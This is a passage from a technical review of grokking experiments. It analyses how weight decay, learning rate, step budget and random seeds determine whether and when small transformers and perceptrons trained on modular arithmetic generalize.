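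In grokking experiments, the memorizing and generalizing networks both fit the training data almost perfectly, so ℓ_G − ℓ_M is close to zero, and so is the lower threshold. Nearly any amount of decay should therefore favour generalization in the end. This agrees with Varma and colleagues, who found that the smallest training set that allowed generalization didn't change with the strength of decay. But the lower edges measured in experiments are well above zero, so they probably reflect mostly how far a network gets before training stops.

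The argument compares only the end states of training, not how long it takes to reach them. It also treats decay as a penalty inside the loss, which is not quite how AdamW applies it.

### The lower edge

Verma measured the lower edge for a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads, a width of 128 and about 820,000 weights. Verma trained it on half the table for addition mod 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and minibatches of 512. The sweep covered 13 values of weight decay λ with 10 to 30 seeds each, for 210 runs in total. A logistic fit of the grok rate against log λ places the lower edge at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Almost no runs below the edge generalized, and roughly 90 to 100% did between λ = 0.1 and 2.0.

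The interval reflects only the variation between seeds within one protocol, and the edge moved when the protocol changed. In a second sweep of 280 runs, Verma pooled four arithmetic operations, used seven strengths of decay and trained for 10,000 epochs. The edge for the same small transformer was 0.0077, with an interval from 0.0056 to 0.0106 that doesn't overlap with the first. The edge also wasn't very sharp. With a larger transformer included, 7 of 40 runs generalized at λ = 0.003, and the count reached 40 of 40 only at 0.07, more than twenty times higher. Verma attributes the difference between the two sweeps to the mix of tasks and the grid, and keeps 0.0158 as the reference value for addition.

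Kataria puts the border much higher, at about λ = 1. In that grid of 384 perceptron settings, fewer than 60% of the runs at λ = 0.1 generalized, while nearly all of those at λ ≥ 1.0 did, whatever the learning rate. Kataria conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable below the border, so a network would stay at that solution however long it trained.

The data don't support so strong a claim. Every run ended by step 150,000, so the runs can't show what happens with unlimited training. A good share of the networks at λ = 0.1 apparently did generalize, which they couldn't have done from a stable memorizing solution. The grid's four values of λ (0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3) are also too coarse to show how sharp the border is.

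Ootani found both edges in a single sweep. The network was a transformer with only 11,856 weights, which its makers had already trained briefly on English text. Ootani trained it further on addition mod 10, using 80 of the 100 possible sums:

| Weight decay λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok rate | 20% | 27% | 90% | 0% |
| Average best held-out accuracy | 42% | 40% | 82% | 2% |

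The paper lists ten seeds per column, which can't produce a 27% success rate. That rate matches the 81 successes out of 300 in another of Ootani's experiments with the same task and weight decay, so it probably comes from there.

The rate hardly changes between λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 because the runs are too short for such weak decay to have much effect. At a learning rate of 0.003, a decay of 0.01 shrinks each weight by 0.003% per step, so a weight that received no gradient would need about 23,000 steps to halve. With 80 examples in batches of 16, even 1,500 epochs are only 7,500 steps. At λ = 0.1 the halving time is 2,300 steps, well within the run.

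Ootani's 70% threshold for success is low for this task. A network that memorized 80 of the 100 sums and otherwise relied on the symmetry of addition would get about 73% of the held-out sums right, so some of the networks counted as successes may have used this shortcut. At a threshold of 80%, which Ootani also reports, the success rates are 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%, so they still rise and then fall.

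### From grokking to comprehension

Inside the window, stronger decay mainly makes networks generalize sooner. Verma's transformers took 1,090 epochs to generalize at λ = 0.1 and 83 epochs at λ = 2.0. An epoch in this set-up is nine or ten steps, so the time fell from roughly 10,000 steps to about 800. *Towards Understanding Grokking* counts a run as grokking only if it generalizes at least 1,000 steps after fitting the training data, so the runs at λ = 2.0 count as comprehension. By this rule, the sweep passes from grokking into comprehension, although Verma calls the whole range developmental grokking.

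If time follows a power of λ, the two end points give its exponent:

$$\frac{\ln(83/1090)}{\ln(2.0/0.1)} \approx -0.86$$

Doubling the decay would then cut the time by about 45%. Verma's own exponent is smaller, 0.757 (interval 0.725 to 0.799). It comes from a different formula, in which the time is proportional to (λ − 0.0158)^−0.757 and so goes to infinity at the lower edge instead of at zero. Subtracting the edge from both end points changes −0.86 to about −0.81, which accounts for about half of the difference. Verma cautions that the exponent is based on four values of λ and that the interval leaves out any uncertainty in 0.0158. The interval excludes 0.5 and about 0.63, the two exponents from physics that Verma compared it with. Verma leaves open whether the transition belongs to any class known in physics.

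A simple theory predicts an exponent of −1. It comes from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, who look at the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. They argue that the training loss can be low at any norm above some critical value w_c, while the held-out loss is low only near w_c. A graph of training loss against the norm therefore looks like an L, and a graph of held-out loss looks like a U. A network that starts with a norm w₀ far above w_c soon finds a nearby way to memorize. It then has to wait for decay to bring the norm down, which takes

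$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\lambda}$$

in units of training time. Halving the decay doubles the wait.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to imitate another of the same shape, using 100 training examples and initial weights twice the usual size. As they varied the weight decay λ from 0.03 to 1, the memorization time stayed the same and the time to generalize was inversely proportional to λ. Without decay, the network never generalized within its 100,000 steps. But when they started with weights half the usual size, it generalized quickly at every decay they tried, including zero. Whether the window has a lower edge can therefore depend on the size of the initial weights.

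Ootani calls the rise and fall of the grok rate as weight decay increases the "Omnigrok inverted-U", but the sweep in *Omnigrok* shows only the rising side. *Omnigrok* mentions the upper edge in a footnote, which says that too much decay drives all the weights to zero.

Kataria tracked the weight norm in 20 perceptron runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorization and generalization. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. The size of the norm at memorization didn't predict when a network would generalize, but the rate at which it shrank did. If weight decay alone shrank the norm, reaching 42% of its original value would take 0.87/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is 870 steps for λ = 1 and 8,700 for λ = 0.1. Real networks should take longer, because the gradient keeps restoring the weights that fit the training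 examples.

In both large sweeps, grokking time falls less steeply than 1/λ. Kataria's fitted exponent is −0.64. One likely reason is that the network first has to fit its training data, which takes time that doesn't depend on decay. The formula 30 + 106/λ epochs reproduces both of Verma's end points, and 30 epochs (about 280 steps) is a believable time for memorizing. Two points can't test a formula with two constants, so this shows only that Verma's results don't rule out the 1/λ law. Kataria's fit also leaves out runs that never generalized, which probably flattens this exponent as it does the one for data.

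A network inside the window can also lose what it has learned. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four weight decay strengths (λ). At the end, all five still generalized with λ = 0.1, four with 0.5, three with 1.0 and four with 2.0. In one run that was studied for longer, held-out accuracy fell to 46%. Five seeds per setting are too few to tell whether stronger decay makes such losses more likely. But the runs do show that a window based on whether networks ever generalized is wider than one based on their final accuracy.

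### The upper edge

Verma reports that all attention heads collapse to the same pattern at λ = 10, which is above the window's upper edge. Networks still generalized at λ = 2.0, so the edge lies between these two values, and Verma puts it at about 5.

The AdamW update rule suggests why strong decay stops a network from fitting. The gradient part of the update moves a weight by roughly η per step at most, because AdamW divides each gradient by its own typical size. Decay removes ηλ|θ| from the same weight. The two balance when

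$$|\theta| \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

so decay limits how large a weight can stay. At λ = 2 the limit is about 0.5, and at λ = 10 it is about 0.1. If the network needs larger weights than that to give confident answers, it can't fit its data however long it trains.

The learning rate cancels out of this balance. If the estimate is right, the upper edge under AdamW depends on λ itself, whereas the lower edge is affected by how long the weights take to shrink, which depends on ηλ. The estimate must be incomplete, since confusion in the toy-model maps of *Towards Understanding Grokking* required a high learning rate as well as strong decay. Large steps make training noisy, and that noise alone can prevent a fit.

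Ootani's tiny transformer failed at λ = 1, where Verma's did well. Its best held-out accuracy averaged 2%, whereas giving the same digit every time would score about 10%. The networks had probably stopped outputting digits, since their vocabulary has 512 symbols. A network 16 numbers wide has few weights to add together, so each one has to be larger, and a limit of about 1 on each weight may already be too tight.

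That would suggest that larger networks tolerate more decay, but in Verma's experiments a transformer at the other end of the scale, with 85 million weights, collapsed by epoch 3,000 at λ = 1. Verma kept the learning rate at 0.001 for every size, which may be too high for a twelve-layer network, so decay might not be the only cause. Two networks at opposite extremes of size don't establish a trend in either direction.

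Kataria's grid shows no upper edge up to λ = 3, the largest value tested, where nearly all the perceptrons generalized. The runs that diverged were in the opposite corner of the grid, with low decay, so stronger decay seems to have kept training stable in this experiment.

### Edges up to sixty times apart

Kataria's weight decay border of about 1.0 is about 63 times Verma's 0.0158. The table compares the three studies and gives the per-step shrinkage for each.

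| Study | Outcome | λ | Per-step shrinkage ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | fitted lower edge | 0.0158 | 0.000016 |
| Verma | 90 to 100% generalize | 0.1 to 2 | 0.0001 to 0.002 |
| Verma | collapse | 10 | 0.01 |
| Ootani | 90% generalize | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Ootani | none generalize | 1 | 0.003 |
| Kataria | under 60% generalize | 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.003 |
| Kataria | nearly all generalize | 1 to 3 | 0.001 to 0.09 |

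Much of the sixtyfold gap between Kataria's weight decay of 1.0 and Verma's 0.0158 arises because the two values correspond to different success rates. Nearly every run generalizes at Kataria's value, while roughly half do at Verma's. In Verma's transformers, 90 to 100% of runs generalize at λ = 0.1, so the gap at similar success rates is about tenfold.

Several differences in the set-ups could produce the rest:

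- **Step budget.** A longer budget moves the lower edge down, as it does the border along the data axis. This matters for Ootani's runs of at most 7,500 steps, but it doesn't explain the gap between the other two. Kataria allowed 150,000 steps, and the 10,000 epochs of Verma's second sweep come to about 92,000.
- **Batch size.** Decay acts once per step, so with nine minibatches per epoch it acts nine times in each pass through the data. In Kataria's full-batch runs it acts once. Minibatches also add noise, which Power and colleagues found helpful.
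- **Model size and type.** Kataria trained perceptrons, and in Verma's own comparison a perceptron needed more decay than the transformers did. Size alone made little clear difference at the lower edge. In the second sweep, Verma's transformer with 19 million weights had an edge of 0.0128 against 0.0077 for the small one, but the two intervals overlap.
- **Data.** Kataria's rates pool four data fractions. Runs at a fraction of 0.3 are slow to generalize and more likely to hit the limit than Verma's runs at 0.5.

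The optimizer can produce an even larger gap in λ without much difference in what happens to the weights. Take a run with SGD, a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and an L2 penalty with λ = 0.002. Momentum carries nine tenths of each step into the next, so every push from the penalty is repeated at 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on of its original strength. The pushes add up to ten times the first one. The weights therefore shrink by about

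$$10 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 = 0.0002$$

of their size per step. An AdamW run with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1 shrinks them by 0.001 per step. The two values of λ differ by a factor of 500, but the shrinkage differs by a factor of five. If the SGD run applied decay separately from the gradient, momentum wouldn't amplify it, and the shrinkage would be 0.00002, fifty times less than with AdamW.

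Converting weight decay to per-step shrinkage makes the lower edges easier to compare, but the upper edges still differ. Ootani's networks failed at a shrinkage of 0.003 and Verma's at 0.01, while Kataria's worked at values up to 0.09. This would be expected if the upper edge depends on how large a network's weights need to be, not on how fast they shrink.

### Networks without weight decay

If a lower edge only shows which runs are too slow for the training budget, some networks should generalize without weight decay, and several do. Power and colleagues' division run used no weight decay and took close to a million steps to generalize. Two of Ootani's ten networks generalized at λ = 0, and both still count as generalizing at the stricter threshold of 80%. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) lists other examples, including the two-layer networks in *Grokking modular arithmetic*.

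The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues trained a network on 200 examples to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule, with zero weight decay and initial weights three times the usual size. The held-out loss dropped sharply only after around 10,000 steps. They take this as a sign of implicit regularization, meaning that training favours simpler solutions without an added penalty for complexity, but they don't identify its source.

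Generalization without decay may also be less likely to last. Pearce and colleagues show a small network, trained on modular addition without decay, that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing. According to Ootani, Prieto and colleagues found in 2025 that without regularization, rounding errors in the softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, can prevent grokking. Replacing the softmax with a more numerically stable version restored generalization. A column of failures at λ = 0 may therefore reflect limited numerical precision as well as the lack of decay.

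### What the proofs say about both edges

Theorists have proved parts of this picture for much simpler models. Xu and colleagues study ridge regression, which fits a linear function to data with an L2 penalty on its weights. Their model has far more weights (m) than training examples (n). The examples can fix the weights along at most n directions. The training loss is flat along the others, so its gradient never corrects the weights' random initial values there.

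Those leftover values have no effect on the training examples, but they spoil the answers to new ones. Only decay removes them, by a factor of (1 − ηλ) per step. Without decay they stay forever, so this model never generalizes at λ = 0. For inputs drawn from a bell curve and a target rule of unit size, the time before the held-out error falls to ε is at least

$$t_2 \ge \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{8m\,\varepsilon}\right)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}$$

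where ν² is the variance of the initial weights. In their experiments n was 100, m was 1,000, and both η and ν² were 1. With λ = 0.0001 and an error target of 0.01, the formula gives at least 12,000 steps, and with a tenth of the decay it gives 120,000. Their bound on the memorization time doesn't contain λ, which matches what *Omnigrok* found in experiments. They also prove that the model eventually generalizes, provided that λ is small enough for the chosen error target. That condition guarantees success, but it doesn't prove that stronger decay fails.

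Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, do prove a failure. Each of their n examples has a label of +1 or −1, one useful feature equal to the label times a small number ε, and d features of pure noise. (This ε is the strength of the signal and has nothing to do with the error target above.) The model is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_1 + w\cdot z$$

where x₁ is the useful feature, z is the noise and u, v and w are trainable. It isn't plain ridge regression, because two trainable numbers multiply the useful feature. When both are small they grow slowly, which is what delays generalization. Early in training, the model fits its examples mostly by means of chance patterns in the noise.

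The quantity θ = εuv measures how much of the useful feature the model has learned, and it is 1 when learning is complete. With more examples than noise features and an L2 penalty of strength λ, it settles close to 1 − β instead, where

$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\,(1-d/n)}$$

To reach a given held-out accuracy, θ must exceed some level δ. If 1 − β is below δ, the probability that the model never reaches that accuracy approaches 1 as the data grows. The largest weight decay that works is therefore ε(1 − d/n)(1 − δ).

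Gning and Dohmatob tested this with 400 examples, 360 noise features and a target of 95% accuracy, for which δ is 0.83. At a signal strength of 0.01, the limit on λ is about 0.00017. With λ = 0.001, the model never reached the target, as predicted. When they made the signal ten times stronger, the limit rose tenfold, and the model reached the target at every weight decay they tried. With 395 noise features and a very weak signal, even λ = 0.00001 was too large.

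They also prove that this model groks at λ = 0, so its window has an upper edge but no lower one. Within the window, stronger decay lengthens the delay because it works against the slow growth of u and v, and the delay goes to infinity as λ approaches the upper edge. In ridge regression, stronger decay shortens the delay, because the only obstacle is leftover noise that decay removes.

The modular-arithmetic sweeps look more like ridge regression over most of the window, since grokking got many times faster as decay rose from 0.1 to 2 or 3. They could easily have missed a slowdown just before collapse, because Verma's reported times end at λ = 2 and the collapse is at λ = 10, and any slowdown would lie between them.

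## Learning rate, its product with weight decay, and the step budget

Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, so a short calculation predicts where the border between grokking and memorization lies on a map of learning rate against weight decay. The prediction fits some published maps much better than others.

### How long decay takes to shrink the weights

In the *Omnigrok* account by Liu and colleagues, weight decay brings a network's norm down from W_mem, its value at memorization, to W_c, where the network generalizes. If decay alone acts, each optimizer step multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ, so the number of steps is

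$$n \approx \frac{\ln(W_{\text{mem}}/W_c)}{\eta\lambda}$$

The median norm ratio in Kataria's perceptrons is 0.42, which gives a delay of 0.87/(ηλ), or about 870 steps at ηλ = 0.001 and 87,000 at 0.00001. The delay depends only on the product ηλ, so a learning rate of 0.01 with a weight decay of 0.1 should give the same delay as 0.001 with 1.

If every run stops after 100,000 steps, only networks with ηλ above about 0.0000087 generalize in time. On the phase diagram, this boundary is the hyperbola η = 0.0000087/λ, which is a straight line with slope −1 on logarithmic axes. The weight decay must therefore exceed about 0.0087 at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 0.087 at a learning rate of 0.0001.

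Verma's second sweep, with about 92,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, comes close to this. The formula gives λ = 0.0094 for the sweep's lower edge, which is inside the interval around Verma's measured value of 0.0077. The match is partly luck, since the ratio of 0.42 comes from a different kind of network.

Truong and colleagues derive a more formal version of the formula in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They tested it on a one-layer transformer trained on half the table for addition mod 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The average delay over ten seeds was 1,000 steps, compared with the 870 above. In further sweeps, the delay was nearly inversely proportional to weight decay (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92).

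They also found that the squared norm of the weights fell towards a floor at a rate of 0.0014 per step. Decay alone would shrink the squared norm at 2ηλ = 0.002 per step, twice the rate for the norm itself, so the measured shrinkage was about 30% slower than pure decay. This is what one would expect if the gradient keeps restoring weights that the network needs for its training examples. They conclude instead that AdamW shrinks the weights about 40% faster than decay alone, because they compare the measured rate with ηλ = 0.001, the rate at which decay shrinks the norm.

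The formula does much worse on some of Kataria's own runs. Kataria ran ten of the 384 settings with five seeds each, and the table compares the formula with the results for five of those settings. The measured times are counted from the start of training, so they include the time to memorize.

| Task and data fraction | η | λ | Formula (steps) | Measured average (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division, 0.5 | 0.003 | 1 | 290 | 860 |
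| Division, 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 2,900 | 13,120 |
| Division, 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 960 | 11,060 |
| Addition, 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 290 | 5,660 |
| Addition, 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 2,900 | 1,060 |

At a data fraction of 0.3, the networks took 11 to 20 times as long as the formula predicts, while at 0.97 they took less than half the predicted time. The first and fourth rows have the same ηλ, but their times differ by a factor of 6.6. Therefore ηλ can determine the time only among runs that are otherwise alike, and a phase boundary based on it has to be calibrated for each data fraction.

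### Is memorization only slowness?

Under this account, the border marks only which networks generalize within the step budget. A network with ηλ = 0.000008 is labeled "memorization" on a map with a 100,000-step budget, but it would generalize at around step 109,000. A budget ten times as long would move the border to a tenth of the product. Given enough data, only networks trained without weight decay would keep the "memorization" label however long the budget.

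Kataria's conjecture that memorization is stable below a weight decay of about 1 implies the opposite, since no budget would then be long enough.

Kataria's map poses a problem for the simple account. The smallest ηλ in the grid is 0.0001, for which the formula gives 8,700 steps. Yet fewer than 60% of runs at λ = 0.1 generalized within the budget of 150,000 steps. Scarce data could explain part of this. If the slowdown of 11 to 20 times at a data fraction of 0.3 also applies at η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, those runs need about 100,000 to 170,000 steps, which is close to the budget. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same estimate gives at most 17,000 steps, so the budget shouldn't have mattered there.

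Truong and colleagues prove that a memorizing solution with exactly zero training loss cannot be a stationary point for any weight decay λ above zero. The gradient of the training loss is also zero there, so nothing opposes the decay and the weights shrink. But the usual classification loss never reaches exactly zero. A memorizing network therefore keeps a small gradient that pushes its weights outward, and this push can balance the decay. The theorem covers only an idealized case, and Kataria's conjecture could still hold in real networks.

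Two tests would distinguish a critical weight decay from a limited step budget. The first is to continue the 59 runs that completed Kataria's budget without generalizing. If they generalize in rough order of ηλ, they were only slow. The second is to check the shape of the border on the map. A critical weight decay gives a vertical line, at the same λ for every learning rate, whereas a step budget gives a slanted one. Kataria reports that success at λ = 0.1 depended on the learning rate, which favours the slanted line, though some of that dependence may come from runs that became unstable at high learning rates.

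### The border on a fine grid

The finest map of this plane is the 84 by 90 grid in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, which covers addition mod 23. Each network is a perceptron with one hidden layer of 256 units. It trains for 24,000 steps on 368 of the 529 pairs, a data fraction of 0.70, using full-batch SGD with an L2 penalty and no momentum. The labels depend on accuracy at the end of the run:

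| Label | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Example cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | ends above 90% | ends below 90% | η = 0.87, λ = 0.000033 |
| Grokking | ends above 90% | ends above 90% | η = 2.4, λ = 0.00012 |
| Forgetting | passes 90%, then ends below it | does not matter | η = 1.4, λ = 0.0012 |
| Non-fitting | never passes 90% | does not matter | η = 29, λ = 0.00019 |

There is no comprehension label, so the grokking region includes networks that generalized without a delay. "Forgetting" means that a network stopped fitting training examples it had learned. In the example cell, training accuracy peaked at 95% and ended at 20%.

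The SGD learning rates are much larger than those for AdamW because the loss here is averaged over 8,464 outputs, which makes the gradient tiny, and SGD doesn't rescale it. Weight decay has to be correspondingly weak. When Truong and colleagues used SGD with values that work for AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, their transformer never memorized, and its weights shrank nearly to zero. The same ηλ can therefore produce grokking with AdamW but not with SGD.

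The theory behind the map doesn't rely on the norm falling to a threshold. It starts from a small error that weight decay leaves behind. Decay keeps pulling the weights inward, so the outputs settle slightly short of their targets even when every training answer is right. The gradient keeps acting on this error, and it slowly strengthens the features that match the task. Write S for the strength of one such feature, which measures how readily a change in the weights moves the outputs along one of the wave patterns that make up the correct answers. Its growth is

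$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{S+2\lambda} - S\right)$$

where y is the size of that pattern in the correct answers, a measures how strongly the leftover error feeds the feature, and t is training time. (The λ in this equation is the weight decay multiplied by a constant that depends on how the loss is averaged.) The first term is growth driven by the error, and the second is shrinkage by decay. Both carry the factor λ, so weaker decay slows the whole process down. Each step advances t in proportion to η, and the number of steps needed is therefore proportional to 1/(ηλ) when decay is weak.

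The network generalizes when S passes a threshold. S stops growing at a ceiling of √(λ² + ay) − λ, which falls as the weight decay λ increases. Beyond some λ the ceiling is below the threshold, and the network never generalizes. Just before this cut-off, S approaches the threshold extremely slowly, so the network needs a much higher learning rate to reach it within the step budget. The theory therefore predicts that the border follows a hyperbola at weak decay and turns upward near the cut-off.

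For weight decay λ between 0.00002 and 0.0002, the curve η = 0.000109/λ, where η is the learning rate, fits the border between memorization and grokking well. The border's measured slope on logarithmic axes is −1.17, slightly steeper than the curve's −1. In runs that eventually generalized, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ) across the region.

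The grokking example reached 90% held-out accuracy at step 8,300. The memorization example has a product ηλ about ten times smaller, so it should need about 81,000 steps, more than three times the budget. Continuing that one run would test the memorization label with little compute.

A grid of 1,890 transformers, trained for 60,000 steps each, has a similar border at η = 0.0000169/λ. At the border, ηλ times the step budget is 1.0 for the transformers and 2.6 for the perceptrons, compared with 0.87 in the simple formula. Among the transformers that generalized, the median product of ηλ and the step at which held-out accuracy reached 80% was 0.92.

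The evidence for the upturn is weaker. The fitted cut-off, λ = 0.0007, is exactly where the data used for the fit end. The fit also has the feature start only 0.03% below its threshold and needs a correction factor of about 25 to get the timing right. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* presents these values as effective coordinates rather than measurements. The curve shows that the border has the predicted form, but not that features grow as the theory describes.

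The timing can't show that either, because ridge regression, whose features never change, also generalizes after a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* points out. A separate experiment on 40 pairs of perceptrons, trained on addition mod 97, gives more direct support. During the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra loss term that nudged its features towards those of an already trained network. Both networks had the same starting weights, data, learning rate and weight decay. The nudged networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after 13,500 steps on average, and the others after 20,200, so early features changed the grokking time by a factor of 1.5 at a fixed ηλ.

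### Delay that looks like prevention

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the norm account in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained perceptrons on modular addition with full-batch AdamW and recorded the weight norm when held-out accuracy passed 90%. At weight decay λ = 3, three learning rates spanning a factor of ten gave norms of 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1, while the grokking time changed sevenfold. The norm also changed little when they varied the data fraction from 0.30 to 0.65. But it fell with stronger weight decay, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3.

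This looks like a threshold that every network has to cross, with the learning rate deciding only how soon it gets there. To check, they intervened. At λ = 1, with addition mod 59 and a data fraction of 0.40, networks normally generalize at a norm of 54.6. Shortly after memorization, they began to rescale all the weights at every step so that the norm stayed at a chosen value. The table gives the median grokking time over 16 seeds, with a budget of 30,000 steps:

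| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (15% below normal) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (normal) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (15% above) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (30% above) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm, so none of these values is required. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the held norm, about doubling for every 10% increase, but the growth slowed above 25%.

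A budget of 20,000 steps would have been too short to show this. At η = 0.001, no network held 30% above the normal norm had generalized by then, and Truong and colleagues say they had previously concluded that the higher norm prevented generalization. Within 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 seeds generalized at every learning rate. Truong and colleagues leave open whether networks held at a much higher norm would ever generalize.

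The second row is hard to reconcile with the simple formula. If generalization began when the norm reached 54.6, a network placed at that norm soon after memorizing should generalize almost at once. Instead, the network took about 4,000 steps, roughly as long as one trained freely. Most of that time must therefore go into something other than shrinking the weights, such as building the features that solve the task. The norm seems to control how fast this happens. The steady norm at grokking would then be close to the level at which weight decay and the gradient balance, where a freely trained network spends much of its time.

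Rescaling the weights once during training, to either lower or raise their norm by 30%, changed the grokking time by no more than about 15%. The optimizer soon restored the usual norm.

Networks held at a high norm may behave much like networks with weaker weight decay. Holding the norm 15% above normal at λ = 1 made grokking 3.3 times slower at η = 0.001, and the 1/(ηλ) formula predicts the same slowdown for lowering λ from 1 to 0.3. Truong and colleagues also measured a norm of 63 at grokking for λ = 0.3, the same as in the third row. They argue that weak regularization can't explain the long delays because no value of weight decay brings a network to norms of 63 to 71, but the free runs they used for comparison had λ between 1 and 8.

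This suggests that with weak decay, a network could settle at a high weight norm and stay there for a time that grows exponentially with the norm. It would look stable within any practical step budget but still generalize eventually. Testing this would require training networks at much lower weight decays, with the norm free to change, and recording where it settles.

### Why the measured exponents are smaller than 1

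Kataria's fit of grokking time gave exponents of −0.50 for the learning rate η and −0.64 for the weight decay λ. Both would be −1 if the time were proportional to 1/(ηλ). Doubling the learning rate thus cut the time by about 30% instead of half.

One likely reason, as with weight decay, is the time a network needs to fit its training examples. At Kataria's highest settings, ηλ is 0.09 and the formula gives a delay of 10 steps, but the fastest of the repeated settings averaged 300. If every run needed 300 steps plus 0.87/(ηλ), a power law fitted to the grid's 16 combinations of η and λ would have an exponent of about −0.49 for both, even though the delay itself would still follow 1/(ηλ) exactly.

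That can't be the full explanation. A floor of this kind would make the learning rate matter less when weight decay is already strong, but Kataria's fit with interactions found no clear sign of this. It would also give the two settings the same exponent. As with the data exponent, leaving out the unfinished runs probably brings both exponents even closer to zero.

The shift in the norm at grokking should weaken the effect of weight decay. A network with λ = 0.3 generalizes at a norm of 63, while one with λ = 3 generalizes at 49, so the weights need to shrink less at the smaller λ. If all the networks started from a norm of about 130, which is 55 divided by 0.42, this difference alone would change the exponent of λ from −1 to about −0.87.

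The clamp experiment suggests a weaker role for the learning rate. Grokking time fell as η^−0.57 with the norm held at its normal value and as η^−0.24 at the highest norm. Part of learning therefore speeds up less than proportionally with the learning rate, even when the norm doesn't need to shrink. In the free runs at λ = 3, grokking time fell sevenfold as the learning rate rose tenfold, an exponent of −0.85.

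Exponents near −1 appear mainly where decay is slow compared with memorization, as in much of the spectral-theory map. The hyperbola therefore describes the memorization border, where delays are long, better than it describes the times of runs deep inside the grokking region. A power law fitted across the whole grid combines data from both regions.

### Learning rates that are too high

The formula has no upper limit on the learning rate, but real training does. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along any given direction by a factor that depends on η. If the step is small, the factor lies between 0 and 1 and the error shrinks. If the step overshoots so far that the factor drops below −1, the error flips sign and grows. For the perceptrons in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, the condition for stable training is

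$$\eta < \frac{2}{K + 2\lambda}$$

where K measures how steeply the loss curves in its steepest direction. Matching this to the map gives K ≈ 0.106 and a limit of about 19 at weak decay. Because λ is at most 0.002 in the grid, it barely changes the limit, and the edge is nearly horizontal.

On logarithmic axes the grokking region is therefore roughly a triangle, with the hyperbola on the lower left, the strong-decay cut-offs on the right (the estimated limit for fitting the training data is λ = 0.00084), and the stability edge on top. A longer step budget should move the hyperbola and leave the other two sides nearly where they are. The triangle is a simplification, because the researchers left out a detached patch at high learning rates when they located the border.

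A limited step budget produces memorization where learning rate and weight decay are both low, so it can't explain the toy-model maps in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, where memorization occurred at high decoder learning rates.

Kataria's runs diverged only at high learning rates and low weight decay, which doesn't match the stability condition, under which stronger decay would make divergence slightly more likely. The condition applies to plain gradient descent, but Kataria used AdamW, which takes steps of roughly size η even when the gradient is tiny. Without enough decay, the weights can grow large, and a step of the same size may then disrupt training more. Kataria doesn't test this explanation.

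Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, also found that networks generalized less at high learning rates. They trained a two-layer transformer on half the data and mapped its held-out accuracy after 10,000 steps against learning rate and weight decay. Networks generalized most when both were small. Higher learning rates made the training loss oscillate more, but oscillation alone did not lead to generalization.

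The formula predicts a shorter delay for a larger product, and generalizing within a budget of 10,000 steps requires ηλ above about 0.000087. So "small" here probably means small compared with the unstable settings on the same map. The default values, η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, give a product of 0.0001 and a predicted delay of 8,700 steps. The plotted run memorized in under 300 steps and generalized after about 7,000, which is close to the prediction if it used the defaults.

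Their main proposal is to avoid long runs by using early oscillations in the training loss to predict which networks will grok. Their map of how strongly the loss oscillated during the first 400 steps resembled their map of final accuracy. They compared the maps by eye, and in both they count every network that generalizes as grokking, whether or not it had a delay.

Notsawo and colleagues also acknowledge that no finite run can prove that a network will never generalize. For each data fraction, they predicted the grokking time from a fitted curve and stopped any run that still had not generalized 1,000 steps after that time. This rule saves a lot of computing, but the predicted time depends only on the data fraction. A network with a tenth of the usual ηλ would need about ten times as many steps to generalize, and the rule would stop it long before then.

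## Random seeds, numerical noise and unfinished runs

Networks with the same settings often need quite different numbers of steps to generalize, so stopping each run at a predicted grokking time can misclassify some of them. Manir and Rupa's five transformers, which differed only in their initial weights, took between 32,000 and 80,000 steps. With a budget of 60,000 steps, three would count as grokking and two as memorization.

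A researcher who trains one network per cell records whatever label that single run produces. Several of the largest maps use this method, including the 7,560-cell grid in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* and Kataria's 384 settings.

### Zero out of five

The usual replacement for a single label is the grok rate, the share of runs at one setting that generalize within the training budget. It is only an estimate, and a rough one when there are few seeds.

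Suppose all five seeds in a cell fail. If the true grok rate is p, the probability of five failures is (1 − p)⁵. Setting this to 5% gives

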